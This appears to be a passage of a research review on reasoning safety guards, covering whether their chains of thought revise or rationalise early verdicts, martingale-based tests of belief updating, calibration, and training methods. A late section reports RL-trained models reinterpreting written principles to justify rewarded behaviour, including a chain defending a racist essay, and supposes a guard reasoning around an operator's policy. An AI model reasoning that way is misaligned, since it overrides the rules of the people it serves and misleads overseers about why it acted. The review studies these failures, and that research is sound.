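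They count that last group as justification of an answer the model already had, but the example doesn't require this. Since 500 − 325 is 175, the model needed only the number in the question to repair the step, not the total of 427. The cases in which it reasoned to a wrong total and then gave the right one are better evidence that the answer did not come from the written reasoning.

Planted errors may understate the importance of chains, while steering may overstate the importance of early beliefs. Kang and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing a representation activated a pathway that the model does not normally use. If steering changes an answer, the steered direction can affect the model, but it may have little effect in ordinary use.

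### Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason

The clearest evidence of an early answer comes from instruction-tuned models, which were trained to follow requests but not specifically to reason at length. Cox and colleagues also tried their method on GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train to reason. Their probes were considerably weaker than in the other models on every task except anachronisms, where the AUC still exceeded 0.9. Steering changed barely more answers than the random control did, even on anachronisms.

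They suggest that a model trained in this way does more of its reasoning in the chain and depends less on any early answer. Training that rewards right answers could well have this effect, because it reinforces tokens that help the model reach them. On anachronisms, unlike the other tasks, a probe could read an early signal but steering along it had no effect, so the probe's success was not evidence that the signal caused the answer.

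The failure may also have a technical explanation. GPT-OSS-20B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. Esakkiraja and colleagues left this model out of their steering experiments because they thought its architecture required a different technique, although their probes found a strong early signal in it for decisions about tools. A fair test would apply one steering method to two models with the same architecture, only one of which was trained with reinforcement learning.

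Steering did change the decisions of Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, which are also reasoning models, so training a model to reason at length does not by itself make it immune to steering. The task may matter as much as the training. Deciding whether a volume control can play a song takes one step, while arranging several objects in order takes more. In nearly every study, early answers were easier to read on the simpler tasks.

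None of these experiments used a guard model. GuardReasoner was trained on written chains and on preferences between them, so its training lies somewhere between that of the instruction-tuned models and that of GPT-OSS-20B. Harmfulness, like an anachronism, is often apparent from a prompt's wording, so a guard model probably leans towards a verdict before it writes its chain. Whether that leaning shapes the chain is still untested, but the steering method of Cox and colleagues could test it with only a few hundred labelled prompts.

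## How confidence should change during reasoning

An overturn rate is hard to judge without knowing the guard's initial confidence. A rate of 5% is high if the guard gave its initial verdicts a probability of 0.99, but suspiciously low if it gave them 0.60. Probability theory offers a standard for how often a reasoner that is neither stubborn nor erratic should change its verdict.

Nobody appears to have compared a guard's overturn rate with this standard. On other tasks, reasoning often strengthens a language model's initial beliefs. Guards that reason also tend to end up overconfident.

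### The martingale property

A rational reasoner cannot predict the direction in which its belief will move. If it expected to be more confident after thinking, it should already be more confident now. This is the martingale property. Let p₀ be the probability that a guard gives to "harmful" before its chain, and p₁ the probability after it. Then

E[p₁ | p₀ = p] = p

so among all cases that start at p, the average final probability is also p. The property is closely related to the law of total probability,

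P(X) = Σ_z P(z) · P(X | z)

which states that the probability of X is the average of its probabilities under each possible z, weighted by how likely each z is. If z is the chain of thought, the law requires the guard's no-chain probability to equal the average over its chains.

Suppose a user asks how much bleach it takes to clear a pond, and a guard initially gives "harmful" a probability of 0.70. In two thirds of its chains, it concludes that the user wants to kill a neighbour's fish, and the probability rises to 0.95. In the other third, it concludes that the user is cleaning an empty pond, and the probability falls to 0.20. The average is

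2/3 × 0.95 + 1/3 × 0.20 = 0.70

The average belief has not moved, yet a third of the chains overturn the verdict.

If every chain ended at 0.95, the guard would never change its verdict and would always become more confident in it. Post-hoc reasoning would produce this pattern, which violates the property. But the property does not require any changes of verdict, because a guard whose chains all ended at 0.70 would satisfy it without revising anything.

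### How many verdicts should change

A definite number follows if chains also end near certainty. Take all the inputs to which a guard initially gives "harmful" a probability of p. If every chain ends at 0 or 1, the average final probability is simply the share of chains that end at 1, and by the martingale property this share must be p. When p is above one half, the initial verdict is "harmful" and the remaining 1 − p of the chains overturn it. When p is below one half, the share that overturn it is p. The expected overturn rate is therefore the average, over all inputs, of

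min(p, 1 − p)

The table applies this benchmark to three invented guards that each overturn 5% of their verdicts.

| Initial probability of the chosen label | Benchmark | An overturn rate of 5% is |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 on every input | 1% | too high |
| 0.59 on a tenth of inputs, 0.99 on the rest | 5% | right |
| 0.80 on every input | 20% | too low |

Na's condition, which only caps the overturn rate at ε, treats these guards alike.

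If chains stop short of certainty, as in the pond example, the rate of overturned verdicts can differ from the benchmark. The rate is highest when chains that reject the initial verdict end with its probability just below one half and all the others end certain of it. For a starting probability p above one half, the share s of overturned verdicts then satisfies 0.5s + (1 − s) = p, which gives s = 2(1 − p). A coherent guard can therefore overturn at most twice the benchmark. A rate of 5% is too high for the guard that starts at 0.99, however its chains end. For the guard that starts at 0.80, 5% is too low only if the chains end near certainty.

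A guard can meet the benchmark and still be inaccurate. Suppose a guard starts with 0.70 confidence in "harmful" on every prompt in a set, 70% of the prompts are harmful, and its chains then end in "harmful" at random 70% of the time. It satisfies the martingale property and overturns exactly 30% of its verdicts, but its accuracy falls from 70% to 58%. Researchers would still have to count how many verdicts the reasoning corrects and how many it makes wrong.

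The benchmark also doesn't measure changes partway through a chain. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, derived a related rule that covers every step. They define movement as the sum of the squared changes in a belief, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the belief at that point. On average, a rational reasoner's movement equals the reduction in its uncertainty, so a belief that starts at 0.70 and ends in certainty should have an expected movement of 0.70 × 0.30, or 0.21. A chain that takes the belief from 0.70 to 0.30, then to 0.80, 0.20 and finally 1 has a movement of 1.41, nearly seven times the expected amount, even though it ends at the initial verdict. One such chain proves little, but an average well above 0.21 over many chains that start at 0.70 would show that the reasoning is erratic. When Augenblick and Rabin applied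 the rule to more than 3,000 people forecasting political events, they found about 20% more movement than the reduction in uncertainty warranted.

### Whether the rule applies when a chain brings no new evidence

The martingale property is usually a rule about learning from evidence, but a chain of thought adds no evidence to the prompt. An ideal Bayesian reasoner already knows every logical consequence of what it has read, so its probability would not change while it wrote a chain. This is a reason to doubt that the rule applies to a guard.

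Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, extend the rule to computation. They argue that a good estimator's prediction of its own later estimate should equal its present estimate. Their example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of 101 to 120. Before calculating anything, a sensible person would expect the 20 digits to average 4.5 and estimate a total of 90. Working out that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and finding that the second is 4 brings it back to 90. Once all the digits are known, the total is 78. All the information comes from the problem itself, yet the person could not have predicted whether any step would raise or lower the estimate.

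They present this as an ideal and describe why it is hard to make precise. An estimator could meet the requirement trivially by treating questions about its own later estimates as a special case. They therefore also consider a version in which errors must average to zero over a known set of problems. For one class of problems, they prove that computing a linear estimator of this kind is #P-hard, so an efficient method almost certainly does not exist.

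The version that averages over problems suits guards better. A guard that always picks the most probable token writes only one chain per input, so it could never change its probability under an input-by-input rule. A researcher can instead collect many inputs on which the guard starts near 0.70 and average the final probabilities. If the average is 0.85, the operator could raise every initial 0.70 to 0.85 without running any chains. That average rise of 0.15 did not depend on the guard's reasoning about the particular prompt.

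Resampling cannot test the benchmark, because a guard whose chains never disagree could still overturn 30% of the verdicts that start at 0.70.

### The Martingale Score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether language models' beliefs drift predictably as they reason. They fitted a straight line to the change in belief,

Δb = β₁ · b_prior + β₀ + error

where b_prior is the earlier belief and Δb is the later belief minus the earlier one. The Martingale Score is the estimated slope, β₁. A rational reasoner scores 0. A score of 0.10 means that a belief starting at 0.80 rises by 0.05 more, on average, than one starting at 0.30. He and colleagues call a positive score belief entrenchment, because beliefs that start high tend to rise relative to those that start low.

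They tested six models in three domains:

- forecasting questions from the websites Metaculus and Polymarket
- contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView
- decisions to accept or reject papers submitted to a machine-learning conference

Each model ran without a system prompt, with one that encouraged critical thinking, and with one that told it to argue only for its existing belief. The score was positive in 51 of the 54 settings with a chain of thought. It averaged 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper reviews and 0.103 for contested opinions. These scores are per reasoning step, so their effect can compound. At 0.037 per step, two beliefs that start 0.20 apart would be about 0.29 apart after ten steps.

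The system prompts made surprisingly little difference. Averaged over all settings, the score was 0.072 with the critical-thinking prompt, 0.075 with no prompt and 0.082 with the one-sided prompt. The three negative scores all came from paper reviews with the one-sided prompt, where one would expect the most entrenchment. In debates between two copies of a model about forecasting questions, 12 of 18 scores were negative, but none of the 18 differed significantly from 0.

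He and colleagues measured beliefs by having a separate language model, usually GPT-4o, read the reasoning and give a probability after each step. They asked this judge for its own assessment as an independent observer. The score therefore describes how the written reasoning would change a reader's confidence, which may differ from how the reasoning model's own answer probabilities changed. Other judges, including two people, agreed fairly well with GPT-4o (correlations of 0.72 to 0.88), but they rated the same text, so their agreement does not show whether the scores match the reasoning model's own probabilities.

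The slope also misses some departures from the martingale property. If a guard's chains raised the probability of "harmful" by 0.10 on every input, the slope would be 0, and the increase would appear only in β₀. A guard could therefore have a perfect Martingale Score while its reasoning consistently shifted probability towards one label.

### Entrenchment and accuracy

He and colleagues found that settings with Martingale Scores further from 0 produced worse forecasts. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower is better, and always answering 0.5 gives 0.25. For forecasting with a chain of thought, a Martingale Score of 0 corresponded to a Brier score slightly below 0.25, and a Martingale Score of 0.04 to one above 0.25. The relationship held when they controlled for domain, model, prompt and reasoning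 method. They describe the relationship as causal, but they compared existing settings without varying entrenchment alone. They also concede that they did not establish the link for paper reviews.

A Brier score near 0.25 means the beliefs contained little information about the outcomes. Pushing such beliefs towards 0 or 1 will make forecasts worse. A guard's initial verdicts are usually much better than chance, so the same push could help.

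Suppose a guard starts at 0.70 on a set of prompts of which 90% are harmful. A perfect chain would end at 1 on the harmful prompts and 0 on the rest, raising the average belief from 0.70 to 0.90. This rise is predictable, but it is also correct because the guard started out underconfident. If the guard is similarly underconfident about harmless prompts, its Martingale Score will be positive even though its reasoning is flawless. It would also overturn only 10% of its initial verdicts, while the benchmark predicts 30%. Researchers should therefore adjust the initial probabilities to match observed frequencies before calculating the benchmark.

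Evidence on whether language models start out underconfident is mixed, and most of it comes from forecasting. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) gave models prediction-market prices, but for events that did happen, the models' probabilities were mostly lower than those prices. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) improved its forecasts by pushing them towards 0 or 1. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) also made forecasts more extreme, multiplying their log-odds by √3 (which turns 0.70 into 0.81), but the Brier score worsened slightly, from 0.152 to 0.154. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that models were typically overconfident, and one was almost certain of events that happened only half the time.

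The best clue about guards comes from Chegini and colleagues. When their fine-tuned guard answered without a chain, about 77% of its answers were right, but it often gave probabilities between 0.3 and 0.7. If most of its probabilities were in that range, it was underconfident, and some of the movement towards 0 and 1 during its reasoning was justified.

### Errors in measuring the initial belief

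Random errors in measuring the first belief also distort the Martingale Score, but they cannot easily explain positive scores. If a measurement happens to be too high, the next one will probably be lower, and the belief will appear to have fallen. If it happens to be too low, the belief will appear to have risen. Both make the slope more negative. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, show that a perfectly rational reasoner would get a score of

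−σ² / (Var(b) + σ²)

where Var(b) is the variance of the true beliefs and σ² is the variance of the measurement error. If true beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.20 and the errors one of 0.05, the score is −0.06. An error of that size would be more than enough to hide the average entrenchment that He and colleagues found in forecasting. It could also explain why so many of the debate scores were negative.

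The formula assumes that errors at successive steps are independent, but the judge in *Martingale Score* filled in all its probabilities for a chain in one pass, so its errors were probably correlated. Correlated errors would usually shrink the bias without reversing it. However, a judge that became more extreme simply because it was reading more argument could produce a positive slope, and correcting for random noise would not remove that slope.

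Akke and colleagues corrected the bias by using the belief from one step earlier as a stand-in for the present one, because the earlier belief's error is unrelated to the errors in the latest change. On a simulated rational reasoner, the ordinary score was −0.035 and the corrected score was 0.002. They also studied five language models that chose chemistry and biology experiments and received the results in batches. Even after the correction, the models overreacted to new results, which is the opposite of entrenchment.

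Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, found a third pattern in models of up to 14 billion parameters with no instruction training. Given a piece of evidence, these models usually updated their beliefs in the right direction, but only 30–48% as far as their own probabilities implied. The direction of the error evidently depends on the model and the task. A guard receives no new data while writing its chain, so of these studies, the one by He and colleagues has the setting closest to the guard's.

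### Confidence that rises on wrong verdicts

Chegini and colleagues argue that reasoning inflates a classifier's confidence in its mistakes. They point to chains that end in a false positive, where the probability of "unsafe" rises steadily. They found the same rise for the label "hallucinated" when the task was to check answers against sources. In all four combinations of model and task that they plotted, the average probability ended close to 1.

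A rational reasoner would produce the same curve. Suppose a guard gives a harmless input a 9% probability of being unsafe, and each of its chains ends nearly certain of either "safe" or "unsafe". By the martingale property, about 9% of chains on inputs like this should end in "unsafe". A plot of only those chains would show the probability climbing from 9% to nearly 100%. Evidence that confidence drifts upwards would have to include the chains that ended in "safe".

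*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tracked a model's confidence in its eventual answer as it worked through mathematics questions about images. Confidence rose at about the same rate whether that answer was right or wrong. Some rise is expected, because the measurement follows whichever answer the model finally chose. But if confidence reflected accuracy, it should have risen less on the wrong answers. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) found that the average gap between token confidence and accuracy grew from 0.186 at the first reasoning step to 0.312 at the eighth.

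The guard's final scores are stronger evidence of overconfidence than its confidence curves are. After reasoning, most of the fine-tuned guard's scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, yet 19.4% of its verdicts were wrong. A guard with accurate probabilities would be wrong on at most 10% of the inputs in those two ranges and at most half of the others, so it could have a 19.4% error rate only if no more than about 77% of its scores were that extreme.

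Na found even more polarised scores in GuardReasoner-VL-3B, where 99.8% were 0 or 1. Its F1 on replies was about 77, so it was wrong far more often than a calibrated model with those scores would be. By contrast, the confidence of Na's label-only guard differed from its accuracy by 4.3 percentage points on average, and a simple rescaling reduced this to 1.5.

Scores are polarised because the verdict token comes after a chain that usually states a conclusion, so its probability mostly reflects whether the verdict follows from that chain. Any uncertainty about the input appears as variation between the chains the guard could write. Averaging the score over several chains would in principle recover that uncertainty, but it would help little with GuardReasoner-VL-3B, because its chains rarely lead to different verdicts.

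### What polarised scores cost

An operator who wants fewer false positives can raise the threshold for flagging an input, but this works only if the guard gives wrongly flagged inputs lower scores than harmful ones. At the default threshold of 0.5, the fine-tuned guard that Chegini and colleagues tested caught 76.9% of harmful inputs and flagged 15.3% of harmless ones, or 769 and 153 out of 1,000 of each. To limit false positives to 1%, the operator can flag only 10 of those 153 harmless inputs. If all the flagged inputs had scores near 1 in random order, the new threshold would keep about 50 of the 769 harmful inputs, a recall of 5%. The measured recall was 13.8%, so the scores near 1 still separated harmful from harmless inputs slightly. Without a chain of thought, the same guard reached 40.0% recall at the 1% limit.

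Na reports that GuardReasoner-VL-3B kept about a tenth of its original recall under a 1% limit on false positives. Na gives no matching figure for the label-only guard, so we can only infer that its smoother scores give it an advantage at that limit.

Reasoning does not always cause this loss. On CovidQA, a set of questions for hallucination detection, the reasoning model QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of hallucinations at the 1% limit with a chain and only 26.6% without one. With a chain, it wrongly flagged just 2.4% of faithful answers at the default threshold, so there were few confident mistakes to exclude and its extreme scores did little harm.

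Fine-tuning may account for much of the safety guard's lower recall with a chain of thought. Chegini and colleagues report that fine-tuning on the GuardReasoner corpus lowered the guard's recall at the 1% limit by 15.7% with a chain and raised it by 8.2% without one. If these are percentage points, the original model had a recall of 29.5% with a chain and 31.8% without, so almost the whole gap between the two appeared during fine-tuning.

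They also tried two remedies. Instructing the model to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain raised QwQ-32B's recall on a set of chatbot prompts from 21.5% to 40.1%. Averaging the scores with and without a chain reached 79.2% on CovidQA, better than either score alone. Averaging restores some of the initial uncertainty that the chain removed, which helps because the no-chain score can separate inputs that all score close to 1 after reasoning.

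### Total probability in frontier models

More capable models may be more coherent than these guards. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested whether seven recent models obey the law of total probability. The models could reason before each answer, so the study compares their final beliefs and does not measure how a belief changes during reasoning. Still, a model whose final beliefs are inconsistent would probably not update them rationally.

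Each problem gave the model some records, such as how often several news sources had been right in the past. In separate conversations, the model estimated the probability of an event, the probability of a hidden fact, and the probability of the event given each possible value of that fact. In one problem, three sources report on whether a textile plant will close. The correct probability that one of them is careful is 0.258. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if that source is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, which gives

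0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

A coherent model's direct estimate should match the figure calculated from its answers to the other questions, even if all these answers are wrong. Potash measured the gap between the two in log-odds. Near a probability of one half, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

| Model | Average gap | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 400 |
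| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 1,100 |

The two most coherent models were off by less than 2 percentage points on average. All seven did well when the problem stated every number and required only a simple calculation. The gaps were largest when the records used words such as "usually" and the event depended on several linked claims. On those problems, the average gap was 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. These problems are closer to moderation, where a guard has to judge intent from an ambiguous prompt without being given probabilities.

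Some of the gaps were noise. Potash asked some questions in three wordings to separate unstable answers from lasting inconsistency. GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers would reduce them. Gemini's average gap was the same size, but much of it persisted across wordings. A test of a guard's coherence would also need several wordings, since a single probability given without a chain of thought may depend on how the researcher phrases the request for a verdict.

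Larger gaps between the two estimates went with larger errors in every model (correlations of 0.40 to 0.62). Part of this correlation is automatic, because two estimates that are far apart cannot both be close to the truth. The gap can therefore be used to flag unreliable answers without labelled data, but not to identify which estimate is wrong. The figure calculated from the separate answers was closer to the truth than the direct estimate in only 39–49% of cases, depending on the model.

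Longer reasoning did not make the models more coherent. The two best models wrote the least, and when rewording a question made a model write more or less, the gap did not consistently grow or shrink.

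## How training leads reasoning to defend or revise a verdict

Na expects guards to keep their initial verdicts because of how developers train them, but this is only partly right for GuardReasoner. Its training rewards the correct verdict even when it differs from the initial one, but also teaches the guard to write reasoning that supports one label from the first sentence. Some later guards tie the verdict more closely to the chain of thought, which reduces contradictions between the two but does not show that the chain can correct a mistake. A few developers reward corrections directly, mostly outside moderation.

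### GuardReasoner's two stages of training

Liu and colleagues started with four public datasets of prompts and replies that had labels but no reasoning. They gave GPT-4o each prompt and reply with the true labels and asked it to write the reasoning steps leading to those labels. They told it to keep each step small and to make the reasoning consistent with the conclusion. The resulting chains average 3.6 steps.

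The first stage of training is ordinary fine-tuning, which makes the reference chain and labels more probable. For an input x, a chain r and labels y, the loss is

−log P(r, y | x) = −log P(r | x) − log P(y | x, r)

The first term trains the guard to write GPT-4o's chain, and the second trains it to give the right labels afterwards. Every token has equal weight in the loss, and more than 90% of the tokens belong to the chain.

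The second stage uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of outputs to make one more likely relative to the other. From each training example on which the guard's sampled verdicts were mixed, Liu and colleagues took one right output (r⁺, y⁺) and one wrong output (r⁻, y⁻), with the loss

−α · log σ(β · [Δ(r⁺, y⁺) − Δ(r⁻, y⁻)])

Here Δ is the rise in an output's log-probability since the start of this stage, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constant β, set to 0.01, controls how strongly the loss keeps the guard close to its starting point. The weight α ranges from 0.8 to 1.2 and is larger for examples on which more of the outputs were wrong. To find more such examples, the researchers also sampled from three guards they had trained on different parts of the data.

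For the 1B model, Liu and colleagues report that F1 rose from 74.7 with labels alone to 81.0 after fine-tuning and 82.0 after DPO. The label-only baseline looks weak, since its score fell to 67.5 at 8B, and Na's label-only model on the same 1B base reached 81.4. DPO also seems to add little, since Na's fine-tuning run without it scored 81.93, against 82.05 for the released guard.

### Whether this training favours the initial verdict

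Both training stages reward the correct label, and neither loss includes the initial verdict, ŷ0. Na argues that both stages push the guard towards self-consistency, but any pressure to keep ŷ0 must be a by-product.

Fine-tuning does have a by-product of this kind. GPT-4o knew the label before it wrote its first word, so even the opening of a chain may depend on the label. The guard has to predict that opening without seeing the label. The chains it learns from follow the distribution

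P(r | x) = Σ_y P(y | x) · P_GPT-4o(r | x, y)

To match this, the guard needs an estimate of P(y | x), which is what a label-only classifier learns. Once the chain's opening words favour one label, the rest of the chain should support that label. A perfect imitator would end in "harmful" with probability P(harmful | x), so it would give no more information about the label than a perfect label-only classifier. This fits Na's finding that chains did not improve accuracy on the same base model. A real guard could still do better with a chain if the written steps made the label easier to compute.

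Suppose many prompts ask how to open a locked door without a key. Of these, 70% are labelled "harmful" and the rest "unharmful", but the guard cannot distinguish the two groups, and its initial verdict is "harmful". If the guard perfectly imitated its training data after fine-tuning, it would produce reasoning for "unharmful" on 30% of runs when sampled at a temperature of 1. It would overturn its initial verdict at random on those runs, making it less accurate. Its chains would support whichever label their opening words happened to favour, even if that differed from the initial verdict.

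DPO would change this. On the same prompts, the preferred output ends in "harmful" in 70% of the pairs. If the guard still cannot tell the prompts apart, it learns to answer "harmful" nearly every time, and the overturn rate falls from 30% towards zero, as Na's claim predicts. The small β would hardly prevent this, because the loss, ignoring the weights α, would reach its minimum only after the log-odds of "harmful" had risen by about 85, which amounts to certainty. In practice, training stops long before that, and Liu and colleagues add the fine-tuning loss to keep the guard stable.

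The result is different if some chains use a detail that separates the two groups, such as a mention of the user's own flat. DPO then rewards those chains, including the ones that overturn "harmful". Whether this stage leads a guard to defend or revise its initial verdict therefore depends on whether its chains sometimes use information that was not reflected in that verdict.

DPO also has little effect on the errors that most need revision. If every sampled chain for an input ends in the same wrong label, the guard's own outputs include no correct answer to prefer. The three extra guards help only if their verdicts on that input vary. Both stages count an output as a success if its label is right, even when the argument before it is poor. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not evaluate how well the chain matches the final prediction.

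### Reasoning written with the answer in view

When GPT-4o writes reasons for a known label, it is doing reverse chain-of-thought generation. In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how training on such chains affects a model. The chains come from P(R | Q, A), where Q is the question, A the answer and R the reasoning, but the trained model has to reason from P(R | Q), without being given A. Peng and colleagues argue that the model learns a confident, direct style that works only when the writer already knows the answer.

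They measured a chain's dependence on the answer in three ways:

- Lexical anchoring is the share of the answer's distinctive words that appear in the chain, leaving out words already in the question.
- Trajectory anchoring is the average drop in a model's uncertainty about the next token when it can see the answer. With H for entropy and T for the number of tokens, it equals (1/T) Σ_t [H(r_t | Q, r_<t) − H(r_t | Q, A, r_<t)].
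- Probabilistic anchoring is the fraction of a model's surprise at the answer that disappears once it has read the chain.

Telling the writer not to reveal the answer lowered lexical anchoring slightly but raised trajectory anchoring. Peng and colleagues compare this to telling people not to think of a white bear, since a model that must avoid the answer has to keep track of it. The explanation is plausible, but their measurements do not show that this is the cause.

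Their own remedy is to have the model first write a skeleton, a list of steps with tags such as "plan", "inference" or "backtrack". Each step describes an operation without its result, for example "calculate the ratio" instead of "calculate 0.5". The model then writes the full chain from the skeleton while still seeing the answer. The table gives anchoring scores, rescaled for comparison, and the results of training Qwen3-8B on each kind of chain. ArenaHard consists of open-ended requests.

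| Instructions for writing the chain | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic | ArenaHard | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect question and answer | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 | 50.8 | 33.3 |
| Do not reveal the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 | 51.5 | 35.0 |
| The same, with a threat | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 | 52.8 | 33.3 |
| Write a skeleton first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 56.3 | 40.0 |

When a teacher model fine-tuned to write skeletons produced the chains, the scores rose to 59.5 on ArenaHard and 44.2 on AIME.

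Qwen3-8B scored 70.0 on AIME before this training, so training on ordinary reverse chains halved its score. Peng and colleagues attribute the drop to the chains, but also note that the training data contained no comparable mathematics. Training on chains written without the answer, for the same questions, might have lowered the score similarly. A smaller test on ArenaHard did include such chains. Models scored 45.2 after training on them and 44.0 after training on reverse chains, and a repeat with another teacher model gave 37.8 and 35.4. Writing the chains with the answer in view therefore lowered scores by only about 1 to 2 points on requests like those in the training data.

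The mismatch should be even smaller for a guard. The answers in this study were whole responses, whereas each of GuardReasoner's three labels carries at most one bit of information. If a model's probabilities are coherent, the total drop in uncertainty over a chain cannot, on average, exceed the information in the answer. When the input already makes a label 90% certain, seeing that label adds less than half a bit, so P(R | Q, A) and P(R | Q) are nearly the same. They differ most on ambiguous prompts, where GPT-4o wrote with a certainty the guard cannot have.

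### Making the verdict follow from the chain

Even a guard trained on consistent examples can write a chain that supports "harmful" and then answer "unharmful". *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) calls this under-enforcement and the opposite mistake over-enforcement. The paper's guard, also named ConsisGuard, follows a written policy with 25 risk categories. DeepSeek-R1 wrote its training chains, again with access to the true labels. A language model then scored each chain on whether it applied the policy correctly and whether the label followed from it, and the researchers discarded chains with low combined scores.

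They also trained the guard's internal activations. They identified the attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) that most affected the chain and those that most affected the verdict. They then added a loss that keeps each group's average activations, and the difference between the two averages, close to values measured on high-scoring chains.

The 7B version of ConsisGuard had an average consistency score of 9.39 out of 10 on prompts, compared with 8.02 for its base model. Its F1 on prompts was slightly higher than that of the 8B version of GuardReasoner (81.58 against 80.82), but the two have different base models. When ConsisGuard was trained on GuardReasoner's base model, its F1 was 80.59 on prompts and 80.86 on replies, against 80.82 and 81.22 for GuardReasoner, so the extra consistency did not improve F1. A version trained with DPO had a higher consistency score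 on prompts (9.65) but a lower F1 (80.69) than the full 7B ConsisGuard.

These scores measure only whether the rationale and verdict agree, so they don't show whether the initial verdict can change. Suppose a stable owner asks how to sedate a horse for transport. The guard initially judges the request "harmful", reasons that the user wants to poison the animal, and answers "harmful". The label follows perfectly from this reasoning. The policy check might catch the false premise, but the guard would get no extra credit for recognising routine veterinary care and overturning its initial verdict.

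Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, object to training on reasoning chains that justify a label chosen in advance, so their guard, ARBITER, must argue both sides. Given only the prompt, the base model writes the strongest harmless interpretation of it and, separately, the strongest harmful one. The model then reads both in random order and writes a deliberation comparing them. The researchers fine-tune the same model on this text, followed by the true label.

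If the base model's deliberation favours the wrong side, the correct label still follows it in training, which could teach the guard to disregard its own deliberation. An extra loss counteracts this by pulling the internal representation of the deliberation towards that of the interpretation matching the true label. LR-GUARD, the later version that reasons in hidden activations, handles the problem more directly by copying its teacher's deliberation only where the teacher chose the right label (*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*).

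Islam and colleagues also averaged the loss within each part of the output before adding the parts together, so that hundreds of reasoning tokens would not outweigh a one-word label. Averaged over nine combinations of training and test data, this change raised the dual-hypothesis guard's F1 by 6.5 points, whereas replacing an ordinary chain with the two hypotheses added 1.0. With the standard loss, the dual-hypothesis guard did worse than a guard without reasoning in eight of the nine combinations. The ablation does not include a guard without reasoning trained with the new loss, so it does not isolate the contribution of the reasoning itself.

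It also cannot show whether ARBITER's deliberation overturns an initial verdict, because it compares separately trained guards. Islam and colleagues test whether ARBITER's verdict depends on the phrases it cites from the prompt as evidence, but not whether it depends on the chain of thought. A guard that initially leans towards "unsafe" could write a weak case for "safe" and then reject it. A researcher could test for this by comparing ARBITER's usual verdicts with those it gives when forced to answer before arguing for either hypothesis, or by replacing a weak case with a stronger one.

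### Motivated reasoning from reinforcement learning

Training with rewards can also lead a model to argue for conclusions that contradict its instructions. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, trained Llama 3 8B Instruct in five settings. They rewarded it for complying with harmful requests in one setting and for a fixed preference in the others, such as choosing safe options over risky ones or immediate payoffs over larger delayed ones. They then tested each model with written principles that required the opposite behaviour.

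As training went on, the models followed the principles less often, and more of their chains reinterpreted the principles to permit what training had rewarded. In one chain, the model concluded that a racist essay would benefit society by making people angry and so raising awareness of racism. Another language model rated the chains from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). One of the researchers independently rated 50 of the chains, and the two sets of scores matched exactly in 27 cases and were within one point in 46.

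Howe and Carroll distinguish motivated reasoning from unfaithfulness. A chain could accurately record how a model reached its decision even if that process was biased towards one outcome.

The set-up encouraged some of this bias. In the four preference settings, the prompt asked the model which answer it thought was right before it worked through the principles, so the model began with a verdict to defend. Howe and Carroll acknowledge the problem and tested prompts without that step. In those tests, motivated reasoning usually still increased with training, though less smoothly.

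The same conflict would arise if a guard's training labels disagreed with an operator's policy. For example, a guard trained to flag all detailed drug doses might be deployed at a hospital that allows them. It could then generate reasons why the hospital's exception doesn't cover the case. Tests on unfamiliar policies should therefore include policies that reverse the labels the guard learned, as well as policies that only add new categories.

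Even without such a conflict, rewarding only the verdict can make the stated reasons worse. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, studied models that compare two responses and choose the better one. They measured what share of human experts' reasons the model also gave. In one case, the task was to write advertisements of at most 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the response the experts preferred, but o3 checked the lengths, while o3-mini praised the emojis and a heading that said the limit had been met. Of the experts' four reasons, o3 gave three and o3-mini gave none.

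Training on verdicts alone lowered this share. Wang, Liu and colleagues therefore multiplied the reward for a correct choice by a score for matching the experts' reasons, so a correct choice with no matching reasons earned nothing. The share rose from 25% to 37%, and accuracy on two benchmarks was 3 and 7 points higher than when only the choice was rewarded. A match does not prove that the reasons produced the choice, since a model could learn to add them to a verdict it had already reached. But the higher accuracy suggests that learning to find them also improved the model's judgement.

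### Rewards for changing a wrong answer

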